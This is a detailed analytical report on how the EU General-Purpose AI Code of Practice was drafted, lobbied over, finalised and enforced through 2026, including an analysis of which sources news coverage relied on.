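It is hard to show that the letter moved the date. The Commission had already written "May or June" in its consultation on the guidelines, which opened shortly before the press reported on the letter. But according to Volpicelli and colleagues, the Mission had contacted the Commission "in the last few weeks", so officials may have chosen that date after receiving the letter. Haeck dated the letter to late April, which would make this less likely.

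Euronews gave contradictory accounts of what the AI Office official said about American pressure. On 8 May, Kroet reported the official as saying there was no sense that American companies "are pulling back because of a change in the administration". On 27 June, Kroet (2025), in *EU Commission to stage workshop in effort to push companies to sign*, used the same quotation but wrote that there *was* such a sense. Dropping the negative turned the official's denial into support for the view that American politics was driving the companies away.

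The letter had a clearer effect on the debate about pausing the Act, and that debate helps to explain why the Code could not slip past July. LexisNexis' *EU to finalise GPAI Code of Practice July 2025* (2025) cited an MLex report that the Commission had begun to consider a pause after the letter and a visit by Virkkunen to Washington. Virkkunen then told ministers that parts of the Act could be postponed if standards and guidance were not ready in time. Bird & Bird mentioned a reported Polish proposal to postpone the rules for general-purpose models if the Code was late. By early July, Reuters reported that companies and several governments were citing the missing Code as a reason to delay the Act, so the time the Commission spent winning the companies over strengthened the case for a pause.

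### What the companies saw, and when

Bertuzzi reported on 10 June that discussions were taking place that week with individual AI companies to secure their support. But the companies were "still in the dark" on the parts of the Code that dealt with copyright, so the discussions did not cover that chapter. Copyright and outside testing were the issues the companies had fought hardest over.

On 24 June, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI model providers see revised EU code of practice* that the companies had received a streamlined draft of the measures on systemic risk. The drafters clarified principles such as proportionality, which concerns how much effort a given risk justifies. They kept outside evaluators but set conditions under which a company could use its own staff. They also broadened the risk categories to include fundamental rights and democratic processes.

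These were the subjects that the legislators and campaigners had complained about since March. The AI Office sent companies a draft that moved towards their critics' position, which would be odd if it was simply letting companies edit the Code. The draft also kept the outside evaluators, whom the companies had opposed. But Bertuzzi's summary does not make clear whether the conditions for using internal teams were generous or strict, or whether companies would have to assess the restored risks in every case or only consider them.

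On 27 June, *AI model providers invited to key meeting on EU code of practice* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the AI Office had invited companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to a meeting on 2 July, where it would show them the final version of the code. CADE Project's *European Commission faces pressure as deadline nears for AI Code of Practice* gave the dates as 2 and 3 July and noted that the text would include the previously undisclosed copyright provisions.

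If those reports are right, the companies had the safety measures at least 16 days before the public and the full text about eight days before. The June draft matters more for any claim of capture, because the chairs could still change it. By 2 July, a company would mainly have gained time to decide whether to sign. That was still useful, because its lawyers could start work on a text that a small publishers' association would first see on 10 July.

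The earlier provider workshops had given companies an advantage in discussing drafts that everyone could read, but in June they apparently had a text that most participants lacked. The AI Office had said on its timetable page from March that it "guarantees" all plenary participants "have access to the information and can contribute meaningfully". It is difficult to see how the June draft fits with that promise. The Act's preference for providers is only a weak defence for the Commission, because the Act does not mention early drafts.

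Bertuzzi, who had reported most of this, had little objection in principle. He told Jahangir that codes of practice were meant to be developed with the companies, with contributions from everyone else, and that the Parliament had pushed to involve campaigners and rightsholders.

### Nemitz and Oueslati's charge

The sharpest public criticism was *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025), published in Tech Policy Press on 30 June. It accused the Commission of giving a few leading American companies "privileged access" by meeting them individually and showing only them the latest text. Paul Nemitz had retired that year as a senior adviser at the Commission, where he had once been director responsible for fundamental rights. Amin Oueslati worked on the AI Act at The Future Society, a policy group that supported a strong Code.

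They did not say how they knew about the access. Nemitz may have heard about it from former colleagues, or both may have learned of it from MLex's report on the June draft, published six days earlier. They also went further than MLex by describing the favoured companies as American. The three companies MLex named for the July meeting were American, but it gave them only as examples, and European developers such as Mistral AI had been part of the earlier provider workshops.

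Their argument about incentives is better than their evidence about access. They wrote that some in the EU had made the signatures of large technology companies "the currency of the Code's success". A company could then try to weaken the text, whatever it contained, by threatening not to sign. Their example was Meta's refusal in February, which had been conditional, but their point about bargaining still holds.

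They proposed that the Commission adopt the Code without the companies and give it general validity across the EU, which they believed would compel non-signatories to comply. That overstates what approval could do, and it fits poorly with their own statement a few paragraphs earlier that a company refusing the Code may still comply by other means. They also wrote that the Commission would "have to" propose alternative rules if the Code failed, but the Act only allows it to do so. Even so, the Commission had more options than its pursuit of signatures suggested.

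### What others confirmed

The July meeting has the best support outside MLex. Euronews saw an internal document about a workshop the AI Office was organising for the following week, on the final Code and the "benefits of signing the Code". Kroet's article appeared on the same day as Bertuzzi's and relied on this document rather than on MLex's report, so it confirms the meeting and its purpose. Kroet did not report that the companies would see a text others could not, but a discussion of the final Code eight days before publication makes little sense otherwise.

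The June draft is less certain. STM mentioned the talks with individual companies but attributed them to "latest reports". Five members of the Parliament, including Benifei and Voss, raised the matter in written questions to the Commission just before publication. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* quoted them as asking how the Commission had respected due process when Parliament had no say on significant late changes, "while most providers reportedly received the full text". "Reportedly" suggests that they were relying on the press too. Neither account is a second source for the draft or its contents, and the draft does not appear to be public.

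That is unfortunate, because the members also complained of the "last-minute removal" of provisions on public transparency and the weakening of those on risk assessment. If those provisions were in the June draft and had gone by July, after the companies had commented, their removal would be some of the strongest evidence in the dispute. But the private preview could not have been the cause if the chairs had already cut them by 24 June. The chairs had also made cuts to publication duties in March, so it is not clear which earlier version the members were comparing with the final text. The members knew enough about the final text to object to it on 9 July, so the text, or an account of it, had reached at least some people outside the companies before publication.

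The companies' biggest gain from these meetings may have been a grace period, which was not in the Code. Bertuzzi told Jahangir that the Commission had suggested it to them in private and admitted this only after the press found out. But on the day the Code was published, *EU waiting for companies to sign delayed AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reported in Euronews that providers had asked for the grace period, so they may have requested it before the Commission offered it. A source also told Kroet that signatories would not have to comply fully on 2 August. The Commission's spokesperson had already told Reuters on 3 July that the AI Board was discussing the timing and that the end of 2025 was under consideration. Marcelin and Apraxine later repeated that date to members of the Parliament.

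Officials confirmed at least the idea of giving companies more time. According to LexisNexis' report of 11 July, the AI Office resisted letting companies delay signing but was willing to give them more time to carry out their promises. Comparing the drafts would not reveal this.

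## July 2025 to December 2026: the final text and later verdicts

The Code that the European Commission published on 10 July 2025 was stricter than the March draft in some ways and weaker in others. The chairs made most of the copyright commitments firmer and gave fundamental rights a larger place in the risk assessment. But they deleted the checks on datasets that companies get from others, and turned a promise not to punish whistleblowers into an example of good practice.

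### The final text beside the March draft

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) reduced the safety commitments from 16 to ten, mostly by merging them. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Copyright Chapter* (Peukert and Castets-Renard, 2025) dropped the phrase "reasonable efforts", which had softened three of its measures in the March draft.

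| Subject | Third draft, March | Final text, July |
|---|---|---|
| Risks that every signatory must assess | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; loss of control | The same four |
| Other risks, such as discrimination and privacy | Consider them "as appropriate" | Draw on them to compile a list of possible systemic risks, then analyse the list |
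| Outside evaluation before release | Required for every identified risk, with exemptions | Much the same |
| Checks on whether a company follows its own safety framework | Dropped | Restored, once a year or sooner |
| Whistleblowers | A commitment not to retaliate | An example of a "healthy risk culture" |
| Pirate sites that courts or authorities have recognised | "Reasonable efforts" to keep crawlers away | Keep crawlers away |
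| Datasets from third parties | "Reasonable efforts" to learn whether the crawlers obeyed robots.txt | No measure |
| Output that copies training works | "Reasonable efforts" against memorising that leads to repeated infringement | Technical safeguards to prevent infringing copies |
| Complaints from rightsholders | Accept them, but with freedom to refuse unfounded or excessive ones | Act on them diligently and within a reasonable time |

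#### Fundamental rights

The legislators and campaigners who protested in March wanted discrimination restored to the list of mandatory risks, but the final text left it out. The text did improve the rules on how companies must treat risks outside the four mandatory ones.

A signatory now starts from five types of risk from the Act's definition: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It lists the risks its model could pose, drawing on the chairs' examples, which include discrimination, privacy, freedom of expression, mental health, democratic processes and child sexual abuse material. It then examines the nature and sources of these risks, decides which are systemic, and gives those the same kind of analysis as the mandatory four. The chairs also widened the entry on manipulation. In March it covered only people's behaviour, but it now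 covers their beliefs too and mentions harm to democratic processes.

The company still makes the decision and applies the test that the Act's negotiators objected to, which requires a risk to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. A provider that agrees with the chairs' reasoning from March could follow every step and conclude that discrimination fails the test. But it would have to record its key decisions for the AI Office, so the omission would at least be deliberate and open to challenge.

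CDT's point from March still applies. The Act allows the Commission to write its own specifications if a technical standard neglects fundamental rights, and CDT found it "perplexing" that the same failure could be acceptable in the Code.

The chairs seem to have believed in their narrow reading. On publication day the experts responsible for the safety chapter issued a statement, which the Future of Life Institute published in *Safety & Security Chapter*. They asked the Commission to make clear that the systemic-risk duties apply only to risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities". They had drafted the chapter on the assumption that it would bind about five to 15 providers, and warned that the Act's computing threshold could catch hundreds of models within a few years. They said this after the drafting was over, when it could no longer help them win signatures. Companies had argued for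 the same reading in February and may have helped to persuade the chairs, but that does not necessarily mean the chairs gave in to them.

#### Outside evaluation

The final text's conditions for in-house testing, which MLex's report on the June draft had left unclear, were close to those in the March draft. A company can still do without outside testers if its model is no riskier than a comparable "safe reference model", or if an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days, finds none who are qualified.

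The chairs did loosen one detail. Models released before a cut-off date can serve as safe references without going through the Code's procedures, and the chairs moved that date from 2 May 2025 to the date of publication, ten weeks later.

The rule is demanding in other respects. Evaluators must get adequate access, which can include a model's raw outputs and the version with the fewest safeguards. The chairs suggest at least 20 business days for most evaluations. A company may not store or analyse the evaluators' test runs without the evaluators' permission. The final text also kept changes from the March draft that made it harder for companies to exempt themselves from outside assessment. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, had welcomed those changes, though it found the March draft "considerably diluted" overall.

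CDT's other objection also survived, because outsiders still evaluate only the risks that the company itself has identified as systemic.

#### Copyright

Rightsholders had attacked the March draft for its weak wording. STM had written that "reasonable efforts" could not ensure compliance with EU copyright law, and that having no Code would be better than adopting that draft. In the final text, Peukert and Castets-Renard met much of this complaint. Signatories now commit to exclude recognised pirate sites, rather than only to try, and to obey other machine-readable opt-out signals besides robots.txt, where the March draft had asked for "best efforts". The commitment still covers only signals that standards bodies have adopted, or that are widely used and generally agreed, so the news agencies' difficulty remains until the various sides agree on a signal. For open-source models, a requirement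 to warn users in the documentation replaced the full exemption from the ban on infringing uses.

The final text still commits companies to avoid only those pirate sites that a court or authority has recognised as such. Rättighetsalliansen, a Swedish rightsholders' group, had objected to this limit in *Code of practice for general-purpose AI, third draft*, because it left companies free to scrape any pirate site not yet recognised. Given how long court cases take, this is a real gap in the commitment, but it does not make such scraping legal. The chapter does not change copyright law, and the exception for data mining applies only to works a company can lawfully access.

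The deletion of the dataset check matters more. The chairs had already narrowed it in March, and all that remains is a statement that copyright law still applies to material that third parties have scraped. This limits the value of the firmer rules on crawling, which cover signatories that collect their own data and contractors crawling on their behalf. A signatory that acquires a ready-made dataset has made no promise about where it came from. The published chapter contains no explanation for the cut, which several providers had requested in February.

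The law firm William Fry's note *EU publishes final draft of general purpose AI code of practice* emphasised the stricter duties concerning pirate sites. It also presented respect for robots.txt as a significant change, although every draft had included that commitment.

#### Whistleblowers and self-checks

In March the European Commission's third draft contained a separate commitment not to retaliate against workers who told the authorities about systemic risks. In the final text, not retaliating is the last of seven example indicators of a healthy risk culture, so a company could hardly breach the code by failing to meet it. EU whistleblower law still applies, but in their publication-day statement the chairs referred to "the limitations of current legal protections" and recommended that the AI Office set up its own reporting channel with anonymous communication. They also mentioned "challenging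 legal constraints" on their drafting without saying which passages these had affected.

But the chairs made the paperwork requirements stricter. They restored the check on whether a company was following its own safety framework, which they had dropped in March. It became part of an annual assessment, which a company must do sooner if it has reason to think its framework is failing. They also required companies to keep records of serious incidents for five years instead of three.

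The final text barely changed the condition that the chairs had attached in March to publishing safety documents. Benifei and four other members of the Parliament had complained on 9 July about the late removal of provisions on public transparency. The July commitments do not obviously drop any such provisions from the March ones, so the members may have been comparing the final text with an unpublished draft written between March and July.

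#### Who gained in the last round

This can be checked against the joint paper that Google sent to the German government in February. By March, the companies had obtained all or part of five of its eight main requests. In July, the chairs fully granted the companies' request to delete the dataset check. But they also reversed the concession on following the safety framework and tightened the measures on infringing output, opt-out signals and complaints, all of which the companies had wanted removed or softened.

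So in the round when companies reportedly saw drafts that others could not, they lost ground on more of these requests than they gained. That is evidence against the simplest version of the capture claim, in which private access produced a weaker text. But not having to check other people's datasets may matter more to a developer than the four points it lost. The whistleblower change also favoured companies, though it was not among the joint paper's eight main requests.

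### Reactions to publication

Lawyers' impressions varied with the chapter they read. William Fry described "sharper obligations" on copyright. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission publishes its code of practice for general purpose AI* reported that the chairs had "stripped back" the detail on what a safety framework should contain, and warned of a lack of clarity. Both descriptions are fair. General principles create less work for companies than instructions do, but make it harder for their lawyers to know when they have done enough.

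Legislators' tone softened within days. Agence Europe's *AI Code of Practice* reported that Benifei and Michael McNamara, the Irish liberal who co-chaired the Parliament's working group on AI, had welcomed the Code as a "compromise" and a "first level of protection" but worried about how it would work in practice. Benifei had signed a formal complaint about the same text just before it appeared, so his guarded endorsement suggests that he objected more to how the Commission had handled the last weeks than to the result.

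WITNESS's *The EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) was similarly divided. WITNESS's policy manager, Bruna Martins dos Santos, called the final version "more balanced" than the drafts, but thought that the drafting had put private interests ahead of campaigners' requests on fundamental rights. WITNESS approved of the broader approach to systemic risk but criticised the "closed-doors process conducted with industry". Its reading of the text was unreliable in places. It praised the Code for requiring third-party audits, but also regretted that the Code had no stronger requirement for third-party evaluation. It also wrote that companies must publish detailed documentation of a model's architecture, although the safety chapter requires them to keep that description for the AI Office.

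Other campaigners were less satisfied. Torchio and Goodger (2025) summarised the remaining criticism in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, a brief for the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank. Rightsholders and civil society groups thought the compromises undermined transparency, failed to protect people's rights and gave companies too much room to decide how to comply. Some experts, by contrast, thought the Code stretched the Act too far.

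The companies' complaint hardly changed from draft to draft. In the spring, an unsigned industry paper in the German lobby register, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, called parts of the March draft "overly complex, inflexible, beyond AI Act requirements" and asked for further streamlining. The chairs did shorten the safety chapter, but on 18 July 2025 Meta's Joel Kaplan announced that the company would not sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

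### Signatures and Meta's refusal

Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral AI and Anthropic had committed to signing by 30 July, according to the online entry *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*. Elon Musk's xAI said it would sign only the safety chapter and called the copyright rules an overreach. In September, Torchio and Goodger knew of only one refusal among the largest companies.

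Who signed the Code is weak evidence of whether industry captured it, because companies were choosing between signing and explaining their own measures to the AI Office one by one. Critics could still say that the companies signed because they had got what they wanted, and the Commission could say that Meta's refusal proved that the Code imposed real constraints. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thought signing attractive because the Code offered a "presumption of conformity". Only harmonised standards carry that presumption, but CSET was right that signatories could expect less paperwork and more certainty, which was reason enough to sign a text they disliked.

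Google had attacked the second draft over outside testing and copyright, yet it signed a Code that required more outside testing than that draft and set firmer rules on infringing output. This supports Nemitz and Oueslati's argument that the Commission attached too much value to signatures, because it could probably have conceded less and still got them. This is uncertain, though, since Google also got the dataset check removed, and nobody outside the company knows which clause would have made it refuse to sign.

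Meta's refusal to sign is harder for the critics to explain. The company had complained early and loudly, and the chairs had responded by easing the terms for open models. If the drafters were trying to win signatures, they failed with one of the companies that had campaigned hardest. But capture does not require every company to benefit. A rule can suit Google and OpenAI, which already had safety frameworks, while annoying a rival that releases its models openly.

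xAI's decision may be the most informative one. If the companies had found the safety rules the greater burden, a company free to choose would have left that chapter out. xAI instead rejected the chapters on copyright and transparency, which apply to every provider. That is one company's preference, but it fits with the copyright chapter being where the drafters had made the most measures stricter since March.

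### The energy complaint

Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green who had helped negotiate the Act, found a different fault in the final Code: it appeared to excuse companies in some circumstances from giving any figure for their models' energy use. Annex XI of the Act requires providers to document "known or estimated" energy consumption, and lets a provider that does not know the figure estimate it from the computing resources it used.

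On 29 July 2025, *EU lawmaker slams AI Act's code of practice over energy consumption 'loophole'* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that Lagodinsky wanted the Commission to correct the alleged loophole in its assessment of whether the Code was adequate. The Commission published its assessment three days later without amending the Code. It told Lagodinsky that it could only decide whether the Code as a whole was adequate. On 30 October, *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that Lagodinsky had taken the matter to the European Ombudsman.

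Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies* reports that the inquiry, case 3162/2025/MIK, opened on 19 February 2026. According to the European Ombudsman, Anjinho asked the Commission to respond on energy reporting, clarify why it thought it could not assess individual parts of the Code, and explain how it would decide whether to give the Code general validity. Anjinho wanted a first meeting by 20 March. Legislators have since removed the general-validity procedure from the Act, which leaves only the first two questions.

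Anjinho closed the case on 8 October 2026. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026) presented the outcome as an encouragement to the Commission. The Ombudsman cannot order an institution to do anything, and an encouragement does not change the Code's wording.

Lagodinsky had a good case on the text, because the Act already provides a method for companies that lack an energy figure, and an exemption for missing data is hard to reconcile with that. The energy clause is therefore stronger evidence of a shortfall than the risk list, where both sides had a plausible reading of the law. But the public record does not show who asked for the exemption, so the clause is evidence that the Code was weak, not that companies weakened it.

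If the Commission is right that officials can only accept or reject the whole Code, a single defective clause will almost always survive, because rejecting the Code over it would be disproportionate. Rejection in July 2025 would also have left companies without a code on the day their duties began. The time to fix a clause was before publication, when only some participants had the text.

### Research on the companies' influence

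Torchio and Goodger concluded that the chairs had made "significant concessions", especially in the last few months. They said these concessions and the Commission's declining transparency had led to accusations of regulatory capture. They still called the Code "an acceptable compromise" and thought the Commission had mostly managed the process skilfully.

Torchio and Goodger's new evidence came from experts in the working groups, who said the Commission became noticeably less open around the time of the third draft, after a better start. Their account fits the reports of private previews, but the experts are anonymous. Torchio and Goodger also thanked specialists from Pour Demain and the Future of Life Institute for their contributions. People from both organisations had already spoken to Corporate Europe Observatory, so the two investigations share some sources.

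Their reading of the text has several mistakes that bear on the claim about late concessions. They wrote that the final version no longer distinguishes between kinds of systemic risk, although it still has four that every signatory must assess. They also said that the second draft had made discrimination optional, which happened only in March, and that the copyright measures cover third-party datasets, which the chairs had just removed. They did not compare the companies' submissions with the changes. Their stronger criticism was about timing. A regulator that learns of a danger at release has few ways left to prevent it, and companies have to give the AI Office a full report on a model only by the time they release it. They may deliver the report up to 15 business days late if they act in good faith and send an interim version.

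Later academic work has repeated the charge of industry influence more than it has tested it. *Regulating AI Agents* (March 2026), a paper on how the Act applies to AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence, describes the Code as shaped "to a significant extent" by industry participation. It attributes the companies' room for manoeuvre partly to the law, because legislators added general-purpose AI late in the negotiations and left the rules for it rather vague, so someone had to fill in the detail. That explanation is persuasive, and it does not depend on anyone having acted improperly. On the companies' role, however, the paper cites the article by Nemitz and Oueslati and a Euronews report on Meta's refusal, so it does not independently confirm the 2025 coverage.

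*Governing rapid technological change* (2025) reports a Delphi survey, in which researchers put statements to a panel of experts over several rounds. The panel strongly disagreed that the EU should keep relying on industry self-regulation. One expert wrote that "competition and market dynamics make self-regulation wholly unsuitable". The statement the panel rejected grouped codes of practice with technical standards and conformity assessments, so the result is weak evidence of what the panel thought of this Code, which independent experts wrote and companies chose whether to sign.

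Torchio and Goodger hoped that the Commission would use its second code, on labelling AI-generated content, to show that it had learned from the first. It did so in at least one way, by publishing the working groups' minutes.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to fine model providers since 2 August 2026, but as of early December no fine or formal case against one appears to be public. It is too early to know whether the softer clauses, such as the company's freedom to decide that discrimination is not a systemic risk, matter in practice. The records that companies must keep could matter a lot or very little, depending on how strict the regulator is.

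Torchio and Goodger describe the grace period as a year's leniency for signatories releasing new models after 2 August 2025. It gave companies that had seen the text early no extra protection from fines, because the Commission could not fine anyone, signatory or not, before August 2026. The more lasting benefit is the promise to take a signatory's cooperation into account in later cases. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

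Staffing may limit enforcement more than the wording does. In their publication-day statement, the chairs urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people and the whole team implementing the Act to 200, and to pay enough to attract technical experts. They also complained that nobody at the AI Office was assigned to follow developments at the frontier of AI, because its staff were always working to urgent deadlines.

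The argument over access has moved to the technical standards that are meant to replace the Code. On 27 November 2026 Anjinho asked the Commission to make CEN and CENELEC, the private organisations that write these standards, more open (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

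## Where the reporting got its information: leaks, campaigners, companies and officials

Officials were the most common source of news about the Code. In a sample of 24 news reports published between September 2024 and July 2025, ten relied on a document the Commission released or on something an official said. Seven relied on leaks or unnamed insiders, four on campaign groups and three on legislators.

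No report in the sample originated with a company, but this understates the companies' role because the sample has nothing from February 2025, when Meta and Google publicly attacked the second draft. Agence Europe's report on Meta and DIGIT's on Google would both count as originating with a company.

### The sample

The 24 reports come from 11 outlets and cover the period from the appointment of the chairs to the final Code. The selection is not random and leans towards disputes, so the proportions describe only these reports and not the press as a whole.

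Each report counts once, under the source of its main new information. Most of the official stories are easy to classify, such as Agence Europe's *European Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Reuters' *Code of practice to help firms comply with AI rules may apply* (2025) relied on a Commission spokesperson. Four more outlets covered the release of the final text: the Financial Times in *EU pushes ahead with AI code of practice*, Germany's heise in *AI regulation*, Pakistan's Dawn (2025), and MLex in *AI developers see final iteration of EU code of practice* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Legislators' letters or questions were the source for *EU lawmakers question commission’s selection of chairs* (Bertuzzi, 2024) and for Fortune's 2025 report, which printed the negotiators' letter. Eunews' *Key part of EU AI law under attack from hi-tech industry* (De La Feld, 2025)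 started from the departure of Reporters Without Borders.

Two classifications were arguable. *Industry flags 'serious concerns' with latest draft of EU AI code* (Kroet, 2025) appeared in Euronews the day after the third draft came out. It counts as official because the Commission's release prompted it, but it consists mostly of reactions from lobby groups. Haeck's Politico article counts as a leak because its main new material was the letter from the US Mission, although the Commission's missed deadline prompted it.

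"Leak" here covers any information from an unnamed insider, since readers can't tell whether that person had permission to talk. "Paywalled" means that non-subscribers can read only the opening sentences, so the rest of the article may include a reply.

| Report | Date | What prompted it | Main voices | Does the criticised side reply? | Can readers see the document? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agence Europe | Nov 2024 | Official: first draft | Commission | Paywalled | Yes |
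| Euronews, Kroet | 12 Mar 2025 | Official: third draft | Two technology lobby groups, news publishers, CDT | No | Yes |
| Euronews, Kroet | 8 May 2025 | Official: interview | Unnamed AI Office official | Commission's earlier denial | No document |
| MLex, Newman | 12 May 2025 | Official: public remarks | Lucilla Sioli | Paywalled | No document |
| Reuters | 3 Jul 2025 | Official: statement | Commission, The Future Society, Corporate Europe Observatory | Companies do not | No document |
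| MLex, Bertuzzi | 10 Jul 2025 | Official: final Code | Paywalled | Paywalled | Yes |
| Euronews, Kroet | 10 Jul 2025 | Official: final Code | Unnamed sources, company chiefs' letter | No | Yes |
| Financial Times | Jul 2025 | Official: final Code | Virkkunen, the lobby group CCIA | Not to the charge | Yes |
| heise | 10 Jul 2025 | Official: final Code | Bitkom (German IT association), Virkkunen, a Green MP | No charge of influence | Yes |
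| Dawn | 11 Jul 2025 | Official: final Code | Commission, unnamed officials, campaigners | Officials do, companies do not | Yes |
| MLex, Bertuzzi and Whitford | 25 Apr 2025 | Leak: US letter | The letter | Paywalled | No |
| Bloomberg, Volpicelli and colleagues | 26 Apr 2025 | Leak: US letter | Unnamed people, Commission, Meta | US side did not respond | No |
| Agence Europe, Stieffatre | May 2025 | Leak: sources on the delay | Unnamed sources and experts | No | No document |
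| Politico, Haeck | 6 May 2025 | Leak: US letter, after the missed deadline | CCIA, Microsoft, Mistral, Benifei, campaigners, Commission | Industry does | No |
| MLex, Bertuzzi | 10 Jun 2025 | Leak: talks with companies | None named | Paywalled | No |
| MLex, Bertuzzi | 24 Jun 2025 | Leak: restricted draft | None named | Paywalled | No |
| MLex, Bertuzzi | 27 Jun 2025 | Leak: meeting with companies | None named | Paywalled | No |
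| Eunews, De La Feld | 2 Apr 2025 | Campaigners: a walkout | Reporters Without Borders, legislators, music labels | No | Yes |
| Euronews, Kroet | 30 Apr 2025 | Campaigners: report | Corporate Europe Observatory, Commission | Commission does, companies do not | Yes |
| Agence Europe | About 1 May 2025 | Campaigners: report | The report | Paywalled | Yes |
| Euronews, Kroet | 4 Jun 2025 | Campaigners: complaint | The complaint | Consultants do not | Not yet filed |
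| MLex, Bertuzzi | 24 Sep 2024 | Legislators: questions | Three legislators | Paywalled | Unclear |
| Agence Europe | Late Mar 2025 | Legislators: letter | The letter | Paywalled | Yes, in Fortune |
| Fortune | 26 Mar 2025 | Legislators: letter | Benifei, Commission, Marietje Schaake | Yes | Yes |

MLex published seven of the 24 reports, including four of the seven leak stories. Without MLex, leaks fall behind campaign groups as a source, with three of the remaining 17 reports compared with four. Three of the seven leak stories also concern the same document, the US letter.

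Adding another 12 news items from the same period, most of them short, would not change the ranking of sources. Seven are notices of an official publication, such as MLex's *AI model providers see almost-final draft of EU code of practice*. Three come from campaigners or rightsholders, one from a legislator's briefing and one from Bloomberg's account of the US letter. With these included, 17 of the 36 reports come from officials, eight from leaks, seven from campaigners and rightsholders, and four from legislators.

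Leaked information is more common than the main count suggests, because it also appeared in stories that originated from other sources. At least 14 of the 24 reports contain leaked or unattributed inside information. Kroet cited an AI Office email "seen by Euronews" in the article about the campaigners' investigation. The Financial Times also reported, in its story on the Commission's release of the final text, that officials had been "privately discussing" changes to the Act's timetable.

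The selection also lacks a report from Euractiv, an EU news outlet that had followed the plans for the Code. *Inside the EU Commission's rush to build codes of practice* predicted that model providers would be "in the driver's seat" during the drafting, so the separate workshops would hardly have surprised its readers.

### Who spoke, and who answered

Fourteen of the 24 reports are available in full without a subscription, and the quotations in them look balanced. Nine quote the Commission or its officials, eight quote campaign groups, and seven quote companies or their lobby groups.

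Six of the eight reports that cite campaigners quote Corporate Europe Observatory or its partner LobbyControl. Ten of the 14 reports, including all six of these, appeared on or after 30 April, the day the two groups published their investigation. The groups' claim of "structural advantages" for Big Tech appeared in Euronews three times and in Politico once, and Dawn quoted their charge in its story on the final Code, ten weeks after the investigation. A reader who saw the claim in several outlets might have thought that several reporters had established it.

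Industry mostly spoke through associations such as CCIA, which appears in Euronews, Politico and the Financial Times. Reporters took company executives' remarks from elsewhere. Volpicelli and colleagues repeated Kaplan's remarks from February and a comment Google had made to Politico, and Haeck quoted a Mistral lobbyist from a panel discussion. No AI company appears to have answered a reporter's question for any of the 14.

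Ten of the 14 reports include the accusation that companies had pressed for a weaker Code or obtained one. Of these, only Haeck's includes a reply from the industry. CCIA told Politico that model providers were "the primary subjects of the code" but only 5% of the 1,000 interest groups taking part. The investigators had already answered a similar point from Google, but the other nine reports included neither side of this exchange.

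The Commission answered more often but added little. Four of the ten reports mention a denial, and three of them use the one Regnier gave Euronews on 30 April. Kroet repeated it on 8 May and 4 June, still without mentioning that the Commission itself had announced the separate workshops. In the fourth report, from Dawn, unnamed "EU officials" rejected the claim of watering down, with no explanation of what they thought the critics had misread.

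Some responses also came late. Euronews added Regnier's only after publication, and Fortune added responses from the Commission and Marietje Schaake, one of the chairs, the day after its report appeared. People who read the first versions, or any copies in other outlets, saw only the accusation.

Schaake is the only chair quoted in the 14. The chairs were best placed to explain why a clause had changed, but her comment to Fortune was mostly courtesy. She said the chairs had noted the legislators' suggestions and looked forward "to engaging with all stakeholders further".

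Outlets that quoted different people could also give opposite impressions of what was wrong with the final Code. heise quoted no campaigners and did not report that anyone thought the Code too weak on fundamental rights. The main critic it quoted was Susanne Dehmel of Bitkom, who complained that "ambiguously defined fundamental rights risks" would create legal uncertainty for European providers. Dawn reported that campaigners had accused Big Tech of weakening the Code. The text of the Code gives some support to both criticisms.

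### A campaign report and a restricted draft

Kroet's article of 30 April is based on a campaign report, and it attributes the claim clearly: the headline ends with "report" and the opening sentence uses "suggests". The campaign report is online, so readers can compare the two and see what Kroet left out. The article also includes a reply from the Commission.

The article did not mention that the two groups campaign against corporate lobbying, whereas Reuters did when it quoted one of them in July. Readers also cannot see most of the investigation's evidence, which includes anonymous interviews and confidential lobbying papers.

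The free opening of Bertuzzi's MLex report of 24 June, on the draft that went only to companies, names no source, quotes nobody and does not link to the draft. Yet readers could learn from it that AI companies had a new version, and roughly what the chairs had changed, when no public document revealed either.

The final Code later matched Bertuzzi's summary, at least in outline. But the published Code doesn't show which companies had the draft in June or what they asked for after reading it, which are the facts most needed to support a claim of capture.

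The campaign story was easier to check, but it came out seven weeks after the draft it criticised, when only the last round of changes remained. Readers could learn more from the leaked draft about what was happening that week, but they had to trust that it was accurate.

### What the sources revealed and held back

Officials told reporters plenty about dates and procedure but much less about concessions, such as letting companies sign only parts of the Code. On 8 May an AI Office official told Kroet that this option had not been put on the table "yet". On 10 July Kroet reported that it was still unclear whether companies could do this. Three days later Bertuzzi told Jahangir that partial signing was "really the last card the commission will play", because all the main providers might drop the copyright chapter. By the end of the month xAI had said it would sign only the safety chapter. Reporters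 were right to keep asking about partial signing, but none of these reports shows who proposed it or when the Commission accepted it.

The official in Kroet's 8 May report was also anonymous, which is odd for someone giving mostly reassuring answers. Kroet reported the official's statement that American companies were still engaged in the process, but readers could not tell how senior the official was or whether the Commission had authorised the interview.

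Leaks partly made up for this, since they could prompt an official to comment. Without the leaks, the Commission might have said nothing for weeks about the US letter or the grace period.

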